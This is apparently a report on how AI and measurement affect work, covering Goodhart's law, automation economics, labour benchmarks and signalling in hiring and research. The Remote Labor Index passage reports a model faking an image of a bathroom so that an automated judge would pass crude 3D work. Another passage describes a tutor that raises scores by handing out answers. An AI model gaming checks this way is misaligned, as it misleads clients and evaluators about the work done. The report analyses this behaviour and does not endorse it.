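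El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user. Their measure of the user's satisfaction was correct except that it underestimated how easily the user became hooked on past recommendations. Across 100,000 possible settings, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. But the setting that scored best on the measure had a true score of 986, while the highest true score among the settings was 56,539. They don't regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that maximising a measure can lead to a very poor choice even when the measure correlates well with the goal overall.

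### Where substitution fits

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a measure and a goal can come apart.

*Regressional* Goodhart results from ordinary error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, which will bring in some tall people who play badly. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* nevertheless describes it as the easiest of the four types to overcome, since a statistician can allow for the expected error.

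*Extremal* Goodhart happens when selecting on a measure pushes it outside the range in which people observed its relationship to the goal. For example, the relationship between wind speed and height changes above a certain altitude.

*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone acts on the system and breaks the link that made the measure informative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* suggests answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so length correlates with quality, but padding an answer does not make it more informative.

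*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story in which British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed them.

Substitution fits the extremal variant only loosely, and a causal description suits it better. A translator's skill leads to careful work, which leads to good pages. An agency that buys a translation system replaces the careful work in the middle. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an *intermediary intervention*. It can raise the number of pages (the measure) without changing the translators' skill (the goal), but it makes the two independent.

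If outside developers build the translation system because agencies pay by the page, replacing the translators is closer to the cobra effect. In Manheim and Garrabrant's version of that effect, an incentive leads someone to find and change something that affects the measure but had always been constant. Here, the constant was that humans did the translating. Manheim and Garrabrant class this as adversarial, but the developers need not deceive anyone or wish the translators harm.

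All this assumes that the goal was to learn about the translators. An agency that only wanted pages has lost nothing, but the measure still harms the translators and anyone who cared about their income or standing.

### A budget split between people and machines

A simple example, which is this report's own, shows how suddenly that loss can arrive. An employer has a budget of 100. It spends s on people and the remaining 100 − s on machines. A unit of money spent on people produces one unit of output, and a unit spent on machines produces q units, so

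output = s + q(100 − s).

Money spent on people also supports them, and gives them well-being equal to s. The employer maximises output, and well-being is an unmentioned feature.

Each unit of money that moves from people to machines changes output by q − 1. The employer therefore spends everything on people if q is below 1, and everything on machines if q is above 1. At q = 0.5, output and well-being are both 100. At q = 2, output is 200 and well-being is 0.

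While q is below 1, output looks like a very good measure of how people are doing. Each unit of money shifted to people raises both output and well-being, so the employer looks after people without intending to. This is the gap in step 2 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof, because cutting well-being would save nothing that the employer could use to produce more. Once q passes 1, cutting well-being frees money for something more productive, and the theorem applies in full. Improving machines from q = 0.99 to q = 1.01 raises output by 1% and lowers well-being from 100 to 0.

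The result depends heavily on the assumption that machines can replace people completely. Suppose instead that production needs both, and that

output = √(s × q(100 − s)).

Output is then highest when s(100 − s) is highest, which is at s = 50 for any value of q. Better machines raise output, but they never make it worthwhile to spend less on people.

| How output is made | q | Spent on people | Output | Well-being |
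|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can replace people | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Machines can replace people | 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Machines can replace people | 1.01 | 0 | 101 | 0 |
| Machines can replace people | 2 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Production needs both | 0.5 | 50 | 35 | 50 |
| Production needs both | 2 | 50 | 71 | 50 |
| Production needs both | 100 | 50 | 500 | 50 |

The figure of 50 comes from the square root, which gives people and machines equal importance. If people's contribution mattered less, they would keep less. For example, they would keep 10 if output were s^0.1 × (q(100 − s))^0.9.

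An employer that cared about output and well-being equally would maximise their sum. When machines can replace people, that sum is 100q + s(2 − q), so the employer would keep everyone until q reached 2. By this standard, maximising output alone makes things worse when q is between 1 and 2. Above 2, even this employer would spend everything on machines, because each unit of money moved from people to machines adds more than one unit of output, which in the sum outweighs the one unit of well-being lost. Minimal Balance then fails. Someone who thinks that no amount of output could make up for leaving people with nothing would reject the simple sum and choose a utility function that reflects this.

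The example doesn't allow for sharing the output. At q = 2, the output is 200 units. If the people who used to do the work received 100 of those, they could be as well off as before, with another 100 left over, though nothing in the employer's goal would lead it to share the output.

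## Why do machines take over measured work first?

In the budget example, the employer moved all its money from people to machines as soon as machines became slightly more productive. How soon that happens to a real job depends partly on how quickly developers can improve machines at it, which is much easier when the work is scored.

If a translation agency has kept ten years of translated pages, each with a reviewer's mark, a developer can train a model to imitate the pages with high marks. The developer can also use the marks as a reward, repeatedly adjusting the model to raise them, and can use pages held back from training to test whether each new version translates better than the last. The developer can then turn money and computing power into better translation fairly reliably.

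When a hospice nurse sits with a frightened patient, nobody writes down what the nurse said or rates how well it went. A developer therefore has little for a machine to imitate and no easy way to tell whether a new version comforts people better than the old one.

Employers have their own reasons to automate measured tasks first. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, points out that a manager who gives an existing task to a machine can easily compare the results, because the firm already knows what the task is and how to measure an improvement. Labour is also the largest cost in almost every company's budget, and managers often find it easier to cut costs than to expand into new markets.

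### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue that whether machines will take over a task depends on whether anyone can measure it, and that whether the task is routine is no longer a good predictor. Their model compares two costs for each task.

The *cost to automate* task i is

c_A(i) = Hᵢ / (K × (A + P)).

Hᵢ is roughly how much someone would have to measure to do the task well. K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is the private data that firms hold. A firm automates the task when automating it costs less than the wage, w.

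The *cost to verify* task i is

c_H(i) = w × tᵢ / S.

Here tᵢ is how long it takes to discover a mistake, which is milliseconds for some programming errors and years for a venture capital investment. S is the experience of the person checking. Waiting is expensive in this model even if the checking itself takes ten minutes, because somebody remains responsible for the result until it is known. A firm pays for checking only when the cost is below B, the most it will spend on safety.

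Doubling the world's computing power halves the cost of automating every task, but there is no comparable way to double human experience. Catalini, Hui and Wu therefore expect machines to take on new tasks faster than people become able to check them. They define the *measurability gap* as the share of tasks that machines can do for less than a worker's wage, minus the share that people can afford to check.

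The two costs divide work into four zones. The examples for the first two zones come from the paper, and the shares are invented for illustration.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Example | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | Predicting how a protein folds | 30% |
| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | Writing a program too large for anyone to review | 30% |
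| Human Artisan | No | Yes | Cutting hair | 20% |
| Pure Tacit | No | No | Bringing up a child | 20% |

With these shares, machines can cheaply do 60% of tasks and people can afford to check 50%, so the measurability gap is only 10 percentage points. Yet half of what machines can cheaply do goes unchecked. The gap understates the danger because the 50% includes haircuts, which people can check but machines can't do. The paper acknowledges this, and notes that the gap can be negative even when plenty of work remains unchecked.

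Firms still have a reason to use machines in the Runaway Risk zone, because the firms keep the savings while other people suffer much of the harm from undetected mistakes. One of the paper's examples is a tutoring system that earns high satisfaction scores by giving pupils the answers. The school sees the scores immediately but may not find out for years how little the pupils learned.

Economists often describe computers as *skill-biased*, meaning they raised the pay of educated workers relative to everyone else. Catalini, Hui and Wu predict *measurability-biased* technical change instead. Pay for specialists whose difficult work has a clear right answer would fall towards the cost of the computing that replaces them, however long they trained. People would earn more for work that nobody can score, or for taking legal responsibility for what a machine produces.

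### Experts who train their replacements

Checking a machine's work also helps to automate the checking. When a lawyer corrects a contract that an AI drafted, the firm can record the correction and use it to train the next version of the AI. The paper calls this the *Codifier's Curse*. In the paper's model, the stock of knowledge available to machines grows with every hour that experts spend steering and checking them, even if nobody intends to do research.

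A lawyer who expects this gains little by refusing to make the corrections. Few lawyers know anything about contracts that no other lawyer knows, so the firm can pay someone else to make them. Lawyers as a group might be better off if they all refused, but each does better by taking the fee.

Automation may also reduce the supply of future experts, because junior staff learn by doing routine work. In the simplest version of the model, experience settles at

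S = (T + U) / d,

where T is the share of time people spend on measured work, U is the share they spend on simulated practice and d is the rate at which experience fades. If T falls from 50% to 10% and nobody adds any practice, experience eventually drops to a fifth of its old level. Every check then costs five times as much at the same wage.

Catalini, Hui and Wu derive these results from a model whose equations they chose, and they did not estimate either cost for any real task. They also assume that tasks needing less measurement cost less to automate, so the model can't be evidence for that claim, though it shows what would follow from it.

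The observations come from cited studies by other researchers. One group found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Another group found less demand for freelance writing and coding. Both findings fit the model, but neither shows a shortage of experts, which would take years to appear.

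### Benchmarks built from paid work

AI developers also need scores, and they now take some of them directly from paid work. OpenAI built its GDPval benchmark (2025) from tasks in 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals from the same occupation compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In September 2025, these professionals judged the best model's work at least as good as the expert's in just under half of the comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported 71% for its GPT-5.2 model.

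The Remote Labor Index uses whole freelance projects and is much harder. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected 240 projects from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. In one project, a client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Human judges compare the AI's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

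*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported a top score of 2.5%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, roughly twice the score of the next best model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

A low success rate can make work expensive even when each attempt is cheap. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each of 240 projects. At that limit, the total would be $36,000 for about 38 acceptable results, or roughly $950 each, while the professionals earned about $600 a project on average. The real total would be lower, since many projects cost less than the limit, but a client would also have to review all 240 results to find the 38 good ones.

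The testers tried to replace the human judges with an automated one. They tuned it on work by earlier models, 3.3% of which the human judges had accepted. It then accepted 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the human judges accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its crude 3D model could not have produced. A judge can catch this only by inspecting the 3D file, and current models are still bad at operating the software needed to do that. A developer who used such a judge's decisions as the reward would be training models to produce better fakes.

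The Remote Labor Index does not neatly fit the idea that machines take over measured work first. Models still fail at transcribing music, even though a judge can check most notes against the recording. Yet they finish some digital art in minutes, although there is no agreed measure of quality for art. Having a measure helps developers, but other things also matter, such as how many examples they have and whether the model can use the necessary tools.

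Both benchmarks also leave out much of what a job involves. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on them to correlate with real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. A freelancer often has to find out what the client wants before there is a brief. A model could therefore score highly without being able to do a whole job.

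### Warnings about building replacements

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing machine intelligence by whether a machine could imitate a person well enough to fool a questioner. Brynjolfsson thinks the aim of imitating people has drawn researchers, managers and policymakers too far towards *automation*, in which machines do what people already do, and away from *augmentation*, in which machines help people do new things. Workers whom machines can replace lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the machines. In the "Turing trap", people without power have no way to improve their position.

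Brynjolfsson also argues that automation creates less value than tools that make workers more productive. If engineers had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots, but their medicine would still have included bloodletting. Workers now earn more than ten times as much per hour as they did in 1820, largely because tools such as bulldozers made them more productive. Brynjolfsson accepts that this pattern may not continue.

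In *Position*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) apply the warning to benchmarks. Most benchmarks compare an AI working alone with a person working alone, which rewards developers for building substitutes. They provide little information about whether a model asks useful questions, admits uncertainty or helps its user learn. One study the paper cites found that making a model more accurate on its own can make a human–AI team perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when the model will be wrong.

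They propose testing teams as well. In a first trial, programmers would fix real faults in open-source software. Some would work alone and others with an AI, either live or by passing work back and forth. The AI would also work alone. The researchers would measure how many faults each group fixed, and whether the programmers could fix more without help afterwards than they could before.

An obvious objection is that recruiting people takes far longer than running a model on a fixed set of questions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using simulated users for early versions and real people only for systems close to release. They admit that simulated users probably show too little tiredness, bias and variety.

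A harder problem is that developers could game a team's score too, by having the AI do nearly everything to raise the number of faults fixed. The test of unaided skill would guard against that if developers cared about it as much as the headline result. If the AI does better alone than with a partner, as happened in chess after a short period when mixed teams were strongest, the benchmark would give employers a reason to drop the human.

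The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a broader danger in *What failure looks like* (2019). People can use trial and error to pursue any goal they can measure quickly. A campaign can try a hundred messages and keep the one that wins the most votes, but it can't as easily find the one that best helps voters work out whom they should support. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so in Christiano's scenario easily measured goals gradually displace the others. Companies report profits that don't reflect real value, and police forces reduce reported crime without making anyone safer. People notice that something is wrong, but the systems they would use to fix it are also pursuing measurable goals.

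The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this is an extreme version of a familiar problem, in which an agent doesn't do quite what its employer wants. Economists have studied that problem for decades, and Hanson saw nothing in their work to suggest that the losses become enormous when the agent is much cleverer than the employer. People already hire lawyers and doctors who know far more than they do. This is a fair challenge to the most drastic version of the scenario, but economists have mostly studied human agents, who differ much less in ability than people and future machines might, and who have reputations to protect and professional rules to follow.

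### Which tasks go, and who gains

Machines often take over only part of a job, and the effect on the worker depends on which part. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare two American occupations that computers changed over about forty years. Software took over the filing and basic arithmetic of accounting clerks and left them with the harder problems. Scanners and software took over the tracking and pricing done by inventory clerks, which had required training, and left them with mainly counting and stocking.

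| Occupation | What computers took over | Wages | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Mostly simpler tasks | +39% | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | Mostly harder tasks | −13% | +175% |

Fewer people could do what remained of the accounting clerk's job, so those who could earned more, though employment fell. Many more people could do what remained of the inventory clerk's job, so employment rose and pay fell. If the wage figures are averages and hours stayed the same, total pay fell by about 5% for accounting clerks and more than doubled for inventory clerks.

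Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18%. They measured expertise by how specialised the words in the occupation's task descriptions were. This is also a proxy, though workers had no reason to game it.

This is a serious objection to the idea that automating measured work simply makes people worth less to employers. If the measured tasks were the easy ones, automating them might raise the market value of the workers who stay. The same tool can also have opposite effects within one profession. Autor and Thompson expect AI to help senior programmers by taking over routine code, and to lower the pay of juniors, for whom routine code was the skilled part of the job. They think apprenticeships, medical residencies and simulators show how beginners could still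 gain experience, if experts remain valuable enough to justify the cost of training them.

Their historical evidence comes from machines that followed explicit instructions, and they emphasise that AI is different. A programmer could not automate a task that nobody could explain, such as recognising a friend's face in a baby photograph. Modern AI can learn many such skills from examples, and can find patterns that its developers never noticed.

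AI can learn work that nobody scores, as long as the work leaves a record. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and they score it on those predictions. To predict well, it has to pick up some of the skills that the text records, so it may learn to write a decent letter of condolence although nobody ever marked one. The hospice nurse is safer only because so little of the work is written down. Without a score, an employer would still find it hard to tell whether the machine did the job well, but in Catalini, Hui and Wu's model that doesn't stop firms from using it.

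### How far substitution has gone

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US published a count of missing white-collar jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think employers mostly left posts unfilled rather than laying people off.

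The 1.5 million figure is the distance from a trend line, not the number of people machines replaced. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. They also found that in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but almost unchanged in the economy as a whole. Interest rates alone would not easily explain that difference, though the industries that use the most AI may also have overhired during the pandemic.

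Data on AI use show both help and replacement. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic in which an automatic classifier labeled 52% of tasks as helping the user rather than replacing them, up from 47% in 2025. The figures cover only one company's models, and a person who gets more done with AI's help may still leave less work for a colleague.

In *Workforce in motion*, a forecast from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. They estimate that about 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) may still have to change occupation, and that only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. More than 70% of the shrinking employment is in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs, mainly in offices, shops and transport. They also expect much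 of the growth to be in management and healthcare. If technical change were strongly biased towards automating measurable work, highly paid specialists with measurable output should be losing ground too.

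## What happened to hiring once AI could write job applications?

Employers have usually never seen applicants work, so they have to rely on proxies such as CVs, references and cover letters. A cover letter tailored to the job, like a polished report, used to be good evidence about its writer, until language models could produce both in seconds.

### Why a costly letter is informative

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a demanding act can reveal a quality that nobody can observe directly. Such an act, called a *signal*, works because it is easier for people who have the quality than for people who lack it. Economists have mostly applied the idea to education, but it fits job applications just as well.

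Suppose half the applicants for a job are able and half are weak, and getting the job is worth 4 units of effort to any of them. Writing a tailored letter takes an able applicant 2 units, because someone who understands the work can quickly see what to write, but it takes a weak applicant 6. If employers hire people who send tailored letters, an able applicant gains 2 by writing one and a weak applicant loses 2. Only able applicants write letters, so an employer who sees one can be certain its writer is able, even if the letter contains no useful facts.

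The table shows what happens as AI makes letters cheaper. The gains assume that employers still hire whoever sends one.

| Cost to able and weak applicants | Able applicant's gain | Weak applicant's gain | Who writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 | 2 | −2 | Only the able |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 1 | Everyone |
| Almost 0 for both | Almost 4 | Almost 4 | Everyone |

A tailored letter already starts to fail as a signal of ability when AI halves the effort of writing one, even though a weak applicant still needs three times as much effort as an able one. Employers will soon notice that weak applicants also send letters, and will no longer hire everyone who sends one. But when letters take almost no effort, applicants keep sending them for even a small chance of the job. An employer who receives a tailored letter can then give its writer only a 50% chance of being able, the same as before the letter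 arrived.

### Freelancer.com before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this change on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs, all with a budget range of $30 to $250, and the 2.7 million applications workers sent for them between January 2021 and July 2024.

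To measure tailoring, they had a language model score proposals on nine criteria. Five concerned the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal, and four concerned general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The job-specific criteria counted double, but a proposal that was almost a copy of another by the same worker got no points for them. In a small check, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

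Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67. Employers cared mainly about tailoring. When Galdin and Silbert scored tailoring and general quality separately, an extra standard deviation was worth about $27 for tailoring and about $7 for general quality. Workers who spent longer on a proposal usually got a higher score and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average worker spent only a minute and a half on each application, so even very little effort had been enough to make proposals informative.

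For jobs posted after late March 2024, a standard deviation in a proposal's tailoring score was worth only $14.85 to employers. The paper's abstract describes employers as willing to pay for tailoring before language models "but not after", which overstates a fall of about 40%. Employers still valued tailoring, but a high score no longer predicted that a worker would do the job well. The time a worker spent on the proposal still did, but employers can't see that time and could no longer infer it from the proposal. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower on average.

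Employers relied more on reputation instead. The value of one standard deviation of a worker's reputation score rose from $27.96 to $46.24.

These results come from real applications and hiring decisions, although the dollar values depend on a statistical model of how employers choose. They don't show that language models caused the whole change. The average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, and AI may have changed which coding jobs people pay others to do.

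### A simulated market without the signal

Galdin and Silbert built an economic model of the pre-ChatGPT market to isolate the effect of losing the signal. They inferred workers' ability and their cost of doing a job from the prices they asked and the effort they put into proposals. They then simulated the same market with proposals that took no effort to write and were uninformative, so employers had to judge workers by price, reputation, country and how quickly they applied.

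In the simulation, employers hired workers in the most able fifth 19% less often and workers in the least able fifth 14% more often. The average winning price fell by 5%. Able workers with high costs lost the most, because they could no longer show why they were worth a higher price. Reputation and other visible facts were a poor substitute, since they explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

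These changes in who got hired come from a simulation, not from observed hiring, and nobody measured ability directly. The simulation also assumes that proposals become completely uninformative, but employers still placed some value on tailoring in 2024, so the real effect then was probably smaller.

The simulated employers hired weaker workers but paid them less, and came out very slightly ahead, while workers' total gains from the market fell by 4%. If real markets behave the same way, able workers bear most of the loss when a proxy stops working, and the employers who could replace it have little reason to do so.

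### How AI affects people who write their own letters

Freelancer.com launched its AI tool in April 2023 for workers on its more expensive membership plans. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) compared workers with and without access, using more than five million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs. They measured tailoring more simply, by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job description.

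The tool made letters much more tailored, and it helped the weakest writers most. Using it also raised a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by about half, from a base of 7%, though this estimate is imprecise and the benefit faded after two months. Across the whole market, the link between tailoring and hearing back weakened by 51%, and the link between tailoring and getting the job by 79%.

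Workers had used the tool for only 17% of letters. Others may have used ChatGPT, but a minority can be enough to spoil a signal when employers can't tell which letters AI wrote. Cui and colleagues explain why with a short model. The quality of a letter, h, is

h = q + Aρ + ν,

where q is the worker's ability, A is the boost from AI, ρ is 1 for workers with AI and 0 for the rest, and ν is luck. The employer sees only h. If μ is the average ability, the employer's best estimate of q is

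μ + k(h − μ − A × g(h)).

Here g(h) is the probability that AI helped with a letter of that quality, and k is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower when luck matters more.

In their simulations, average ability is 0, the boost is 1, half the workers have AI, and k is ½. Before AI, an employer who read a letter of quality 2 estimated the writer's ability at 1. After AI, the employer thought there was a 68% chance that AI had helped with the same letter and lowered the estimate to 0.66, so a worker who wrote it unaided lost a third of the credit. With AI, that worker would have produced a letter of quality 3 and received an estimate of 1.11. Workers who would rather write their own letters therefore have a strong reason to use the tool.

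Cui and colleagues found no visible change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a finished project. Applicants used AI to write the letter, but employers still hired people to do the work. An able worker who missed out because of the tool was misjudged and lost the job to another person, rather than being replaced by AI.

### Recruiters at large companies

Freelance coding jobs are unusual because they are small and workers' past ratings are public. *Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, reports two field experiments on applications for ordinary entry-level jobs. The *Journal of Labor Economics* accepted the paper in 2026.

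In the first experiment, 137 students at two Dutch universities wrote cover letters to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. Only some could use ChatGPT. Two recruiters from the company then graded each letter without knowing about the experiment. ChatGPT raised the average grade by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and weaker letters improved most. But recruiters were no more likely to say they would invite the applicant to an interview.

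The letters improved mainly in their openings and closings, while recruiters cared most about the applicant's motivation and the clarity of the writing. Students repeatedly asked ChatGPT for help with the section on motivation, without much success. ChatGPT removed more than a third of their language errors but also used longer words, which made the letters harder to read. The sample was small and the students used a 2023-era model, so the result is little evidence of what current models can do.

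In the second experiment, 401 recruiters each graded five of the letters. Those who had to guess which letters involved ChatGPT were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Other recruiters were told which ones did. They did not mark those letters down, but they gave higher grades to the best letters that students had written alone and were more likely to want to interview their writers. A good letter could still work as a signal when recruiters knew whether the applicant had used ChatGPT.

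Abbas Nejad and colleagues used these results in a model of how workers and firms find each other, and estimated that AI-written letters reduce the market's efficiency by at most 0.8%. This is close to Galdin and Silbert's 1% fall in the total gains from their market. Particular workers can still lose a lot even though both overall figures are small.

### Good workers who write badly

The example with costs of 2 and 6 assumed that able workers find letters easy. A good programmer who struggles with English might also face a cost of 6. That programmer would not have sent a tailored letter, so employers would have taken them for a weak applicant. The old proxy was unfair to such people, and AI could make it less so.

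*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments with employers and with investors in new companies. When applicants and founders had ChatGPT, the evaluators' judgements became 4% to 9% less accurate overall, but more accurate for people from non-English-speaking countries. In the paper's model, AI can increase or reduce mistakes, depending on how much it improves experts' applications compared with other people's.

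An older kind of writing tool had a clearer benefit. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) cites an experiment in which software suggested corrections to people's CVs without writing any text for them. The software made the CVs clearer, which led employers to hire more of these people. Cui and colleagues add that those employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired. The corrections apparently helped employers see skills the applicants really had.

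### What employers can use instead

Employers can also look for evidence that is harder to fake. On Freelancer.com, a worker's rank by past reviews became about 5% more important for getting an interview after the AI tool arrived, though no more important for getting the job. This favours people who already have a record. In Galdin and Silbert's later sample, about a fifth of applications came from workers who had never been hired on the site. A tailored proposal had been one of the few ways these workers could stand out.

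A professor writing for Knowledge at Wharton expects letters of recommendation to become more valuable, even if AI helps to write them. The referee's reputation suffers if the candidate turns out badly, and AI does not lessen that damage. But recommendations favour people who know the right referees.

Employers can also use interviews, which may not need a human interviewer. BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI on the Labour Market* describes a study of 70,000 applicants in which interviews by an AI voice agent led to 12% more job offers and 18% more people starting work than interviews by human recruiters. Galdin and Silbert suggest screening methods that AI can't game, or short trial contracts that let an employer watch someone work. A trial is probably the hardest to fake, but it costs far more than reading a letter, and few employers could offer one to all 63 applicants for a small coding job.

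Using AI to read the applications may add a new bias. When Abbas Nejad and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the students' letters, it gave higher scores to those it had helped write, although it was not told which those were. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a similar bias that does not depend on the candidates' quality. An employer who screens this way could end up selecting people partly for their choice of software.

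### When skill itself counts for less

So far, employers wanted able workers but had trouble recognising them. AI could also make employers care less about ability. If AI helps weak workers more than strong ones, their output becomes more alike, and a client may as well hire the cheapest. Economists call this the *commoditisation* of labour.

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, tested the idea on Upwork, another large freelance website, using data on 49,610 workers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. For each quarter, they used each worker's self-description, credentials, reputation and price to predict how many contracts the worker would win. They calculated how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction, and compared occupations more and less exposed to AI.

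After ChatGPT's release, the combined contribution of self-description, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8% in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as translation, relative to occupations with no exposure. The contribution of price rose by 1.1%. In the final year of the data, the fall was 10.1% and the rise was 1.8%. Part of the fall is arithmetical, because the contributions add up to predicted demand and demand there fell by about 7%, but that can't explain the rise in the contribution of price.

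AI's ability to write workers' self-descriptions can't easily explain the whole pattern either, because degrees and five-year records of good reviews, which AI can't supply, also lost importance. On Freelancer.com, by contrast, reputation had become more important, as one would expect if clients still wanted skill and had stopped trusting letters. The two studies cover different occupations and periods, so they don't necessarily conflict.

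Siddiq and Zhang also compared workers with strong and weak profiles. Those with strong profiles had always won more contracts, but this gap narrowed by about 6% more in the most exposed occupations than in unexposed ones. Demand moved towards cheaper workers, though this was statistically clear only in the final year. If clients had started to treat a high price as a sign of quality, demand should have moved towards more expensive workers.

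The main weakness is that the profiles and prices come from a single snapshot in March 2026. Siddiq and Zhang had to assume that the data resembled what clients had seen up to five years earlier, and they could not include workers who had closed their accounts. They also can't tell whether individual clients changed their minds or different clients came to the site.

Commoditisation would harm skilled workers in a way that better hiring could not repair. If a client overlooks a good programmer because of a flood of AI-written letters, a test or a trial might correct the mistake. But if AI has made all the translations about equally good, a client who hires the cheapest translator may not be making a mistake, because the skilled translator's market value has fallen. The 7% fall in demand might mean that some clients had replaced translators with machines, but Upwork's records show only the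 contracts that people won, not who or what did the rest of the work.

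## What happened where people were ranked by papers, code or software use?

Unlike a cover letter, which affects a single decision, a running count can follow people for years. Universities count researchers' papers, some technology firms have measured how much AI their employees use, and a group of hobbyists tracked how much of each old video game they had rebuilt. AI quickly raised all three numbers, but what people lost differed in each case.

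### More papers, and less to learn from good writing

A list of publications is a proxy for a researcher's contribution, and good writing is a much weaker proxy for the care behind a paper. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues examined how AI had affected both. They studied 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review, dating from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from three repositories: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law).

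To find out who had used AI, the researchers had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its word choices with the originals. They counted an author as an adopter from the first paper whose abstract looked machine-written. They compared adopters' output before and after that paper with the output of similar authors who had not adopted AI. They left out core AI research, which was growing fast anyway.

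Researchers who adopted AI posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. The increase was largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43% on arXiv and 89% on both bioRxiv and SSRN. For researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it was 24% on arXiv and 46% on SSRN. A name is only a rough guide to someone's first language, but the pattern makes sense if AI mainly saves people the work of writing in English.

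Some of the rise may be an artefact. An author who posts many papers has more chances to set off the detector, so a productive spell could make someone look like an adopter even if AI did not cause it. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem and do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

More surprisingly, they found that papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were written with it. They measured complexity by the length of sentences and words, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a sign of good research. They found the same reversal in 7,243 submissions to a large machine-learning conference, where they could use the reviewers' scores instead.

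The signalling model explains why polished writing would stop being informative once it took little effort, but not why it would become a bad sign. One possible reason is that the detector probably misses papers whose authors heavily edited the AI's text. The papers it catches would then come disproportionately from less careful authors, and the most ornate of these may be the least edited. An editor can use this reversal only if they know which papers involved AI, because otherwise complex prose could be a good or bad sign.

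Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will fall back on an author's reputation and university, as employers on Freelancer.com fell back on ratings. That would hurt many of the researchers AI has helped, because it would again be hard for a good paper from an unknown department to get attention.

AI also seems to have broadened what researchers read. Adopters became 12% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were slightly newer and no more famous. None of this shows that science is advancing faster. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), an analysis of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, accepts that the models have made scientists more productive, but as its title suggests, more papers do not necessarily mean more discovery.

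### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

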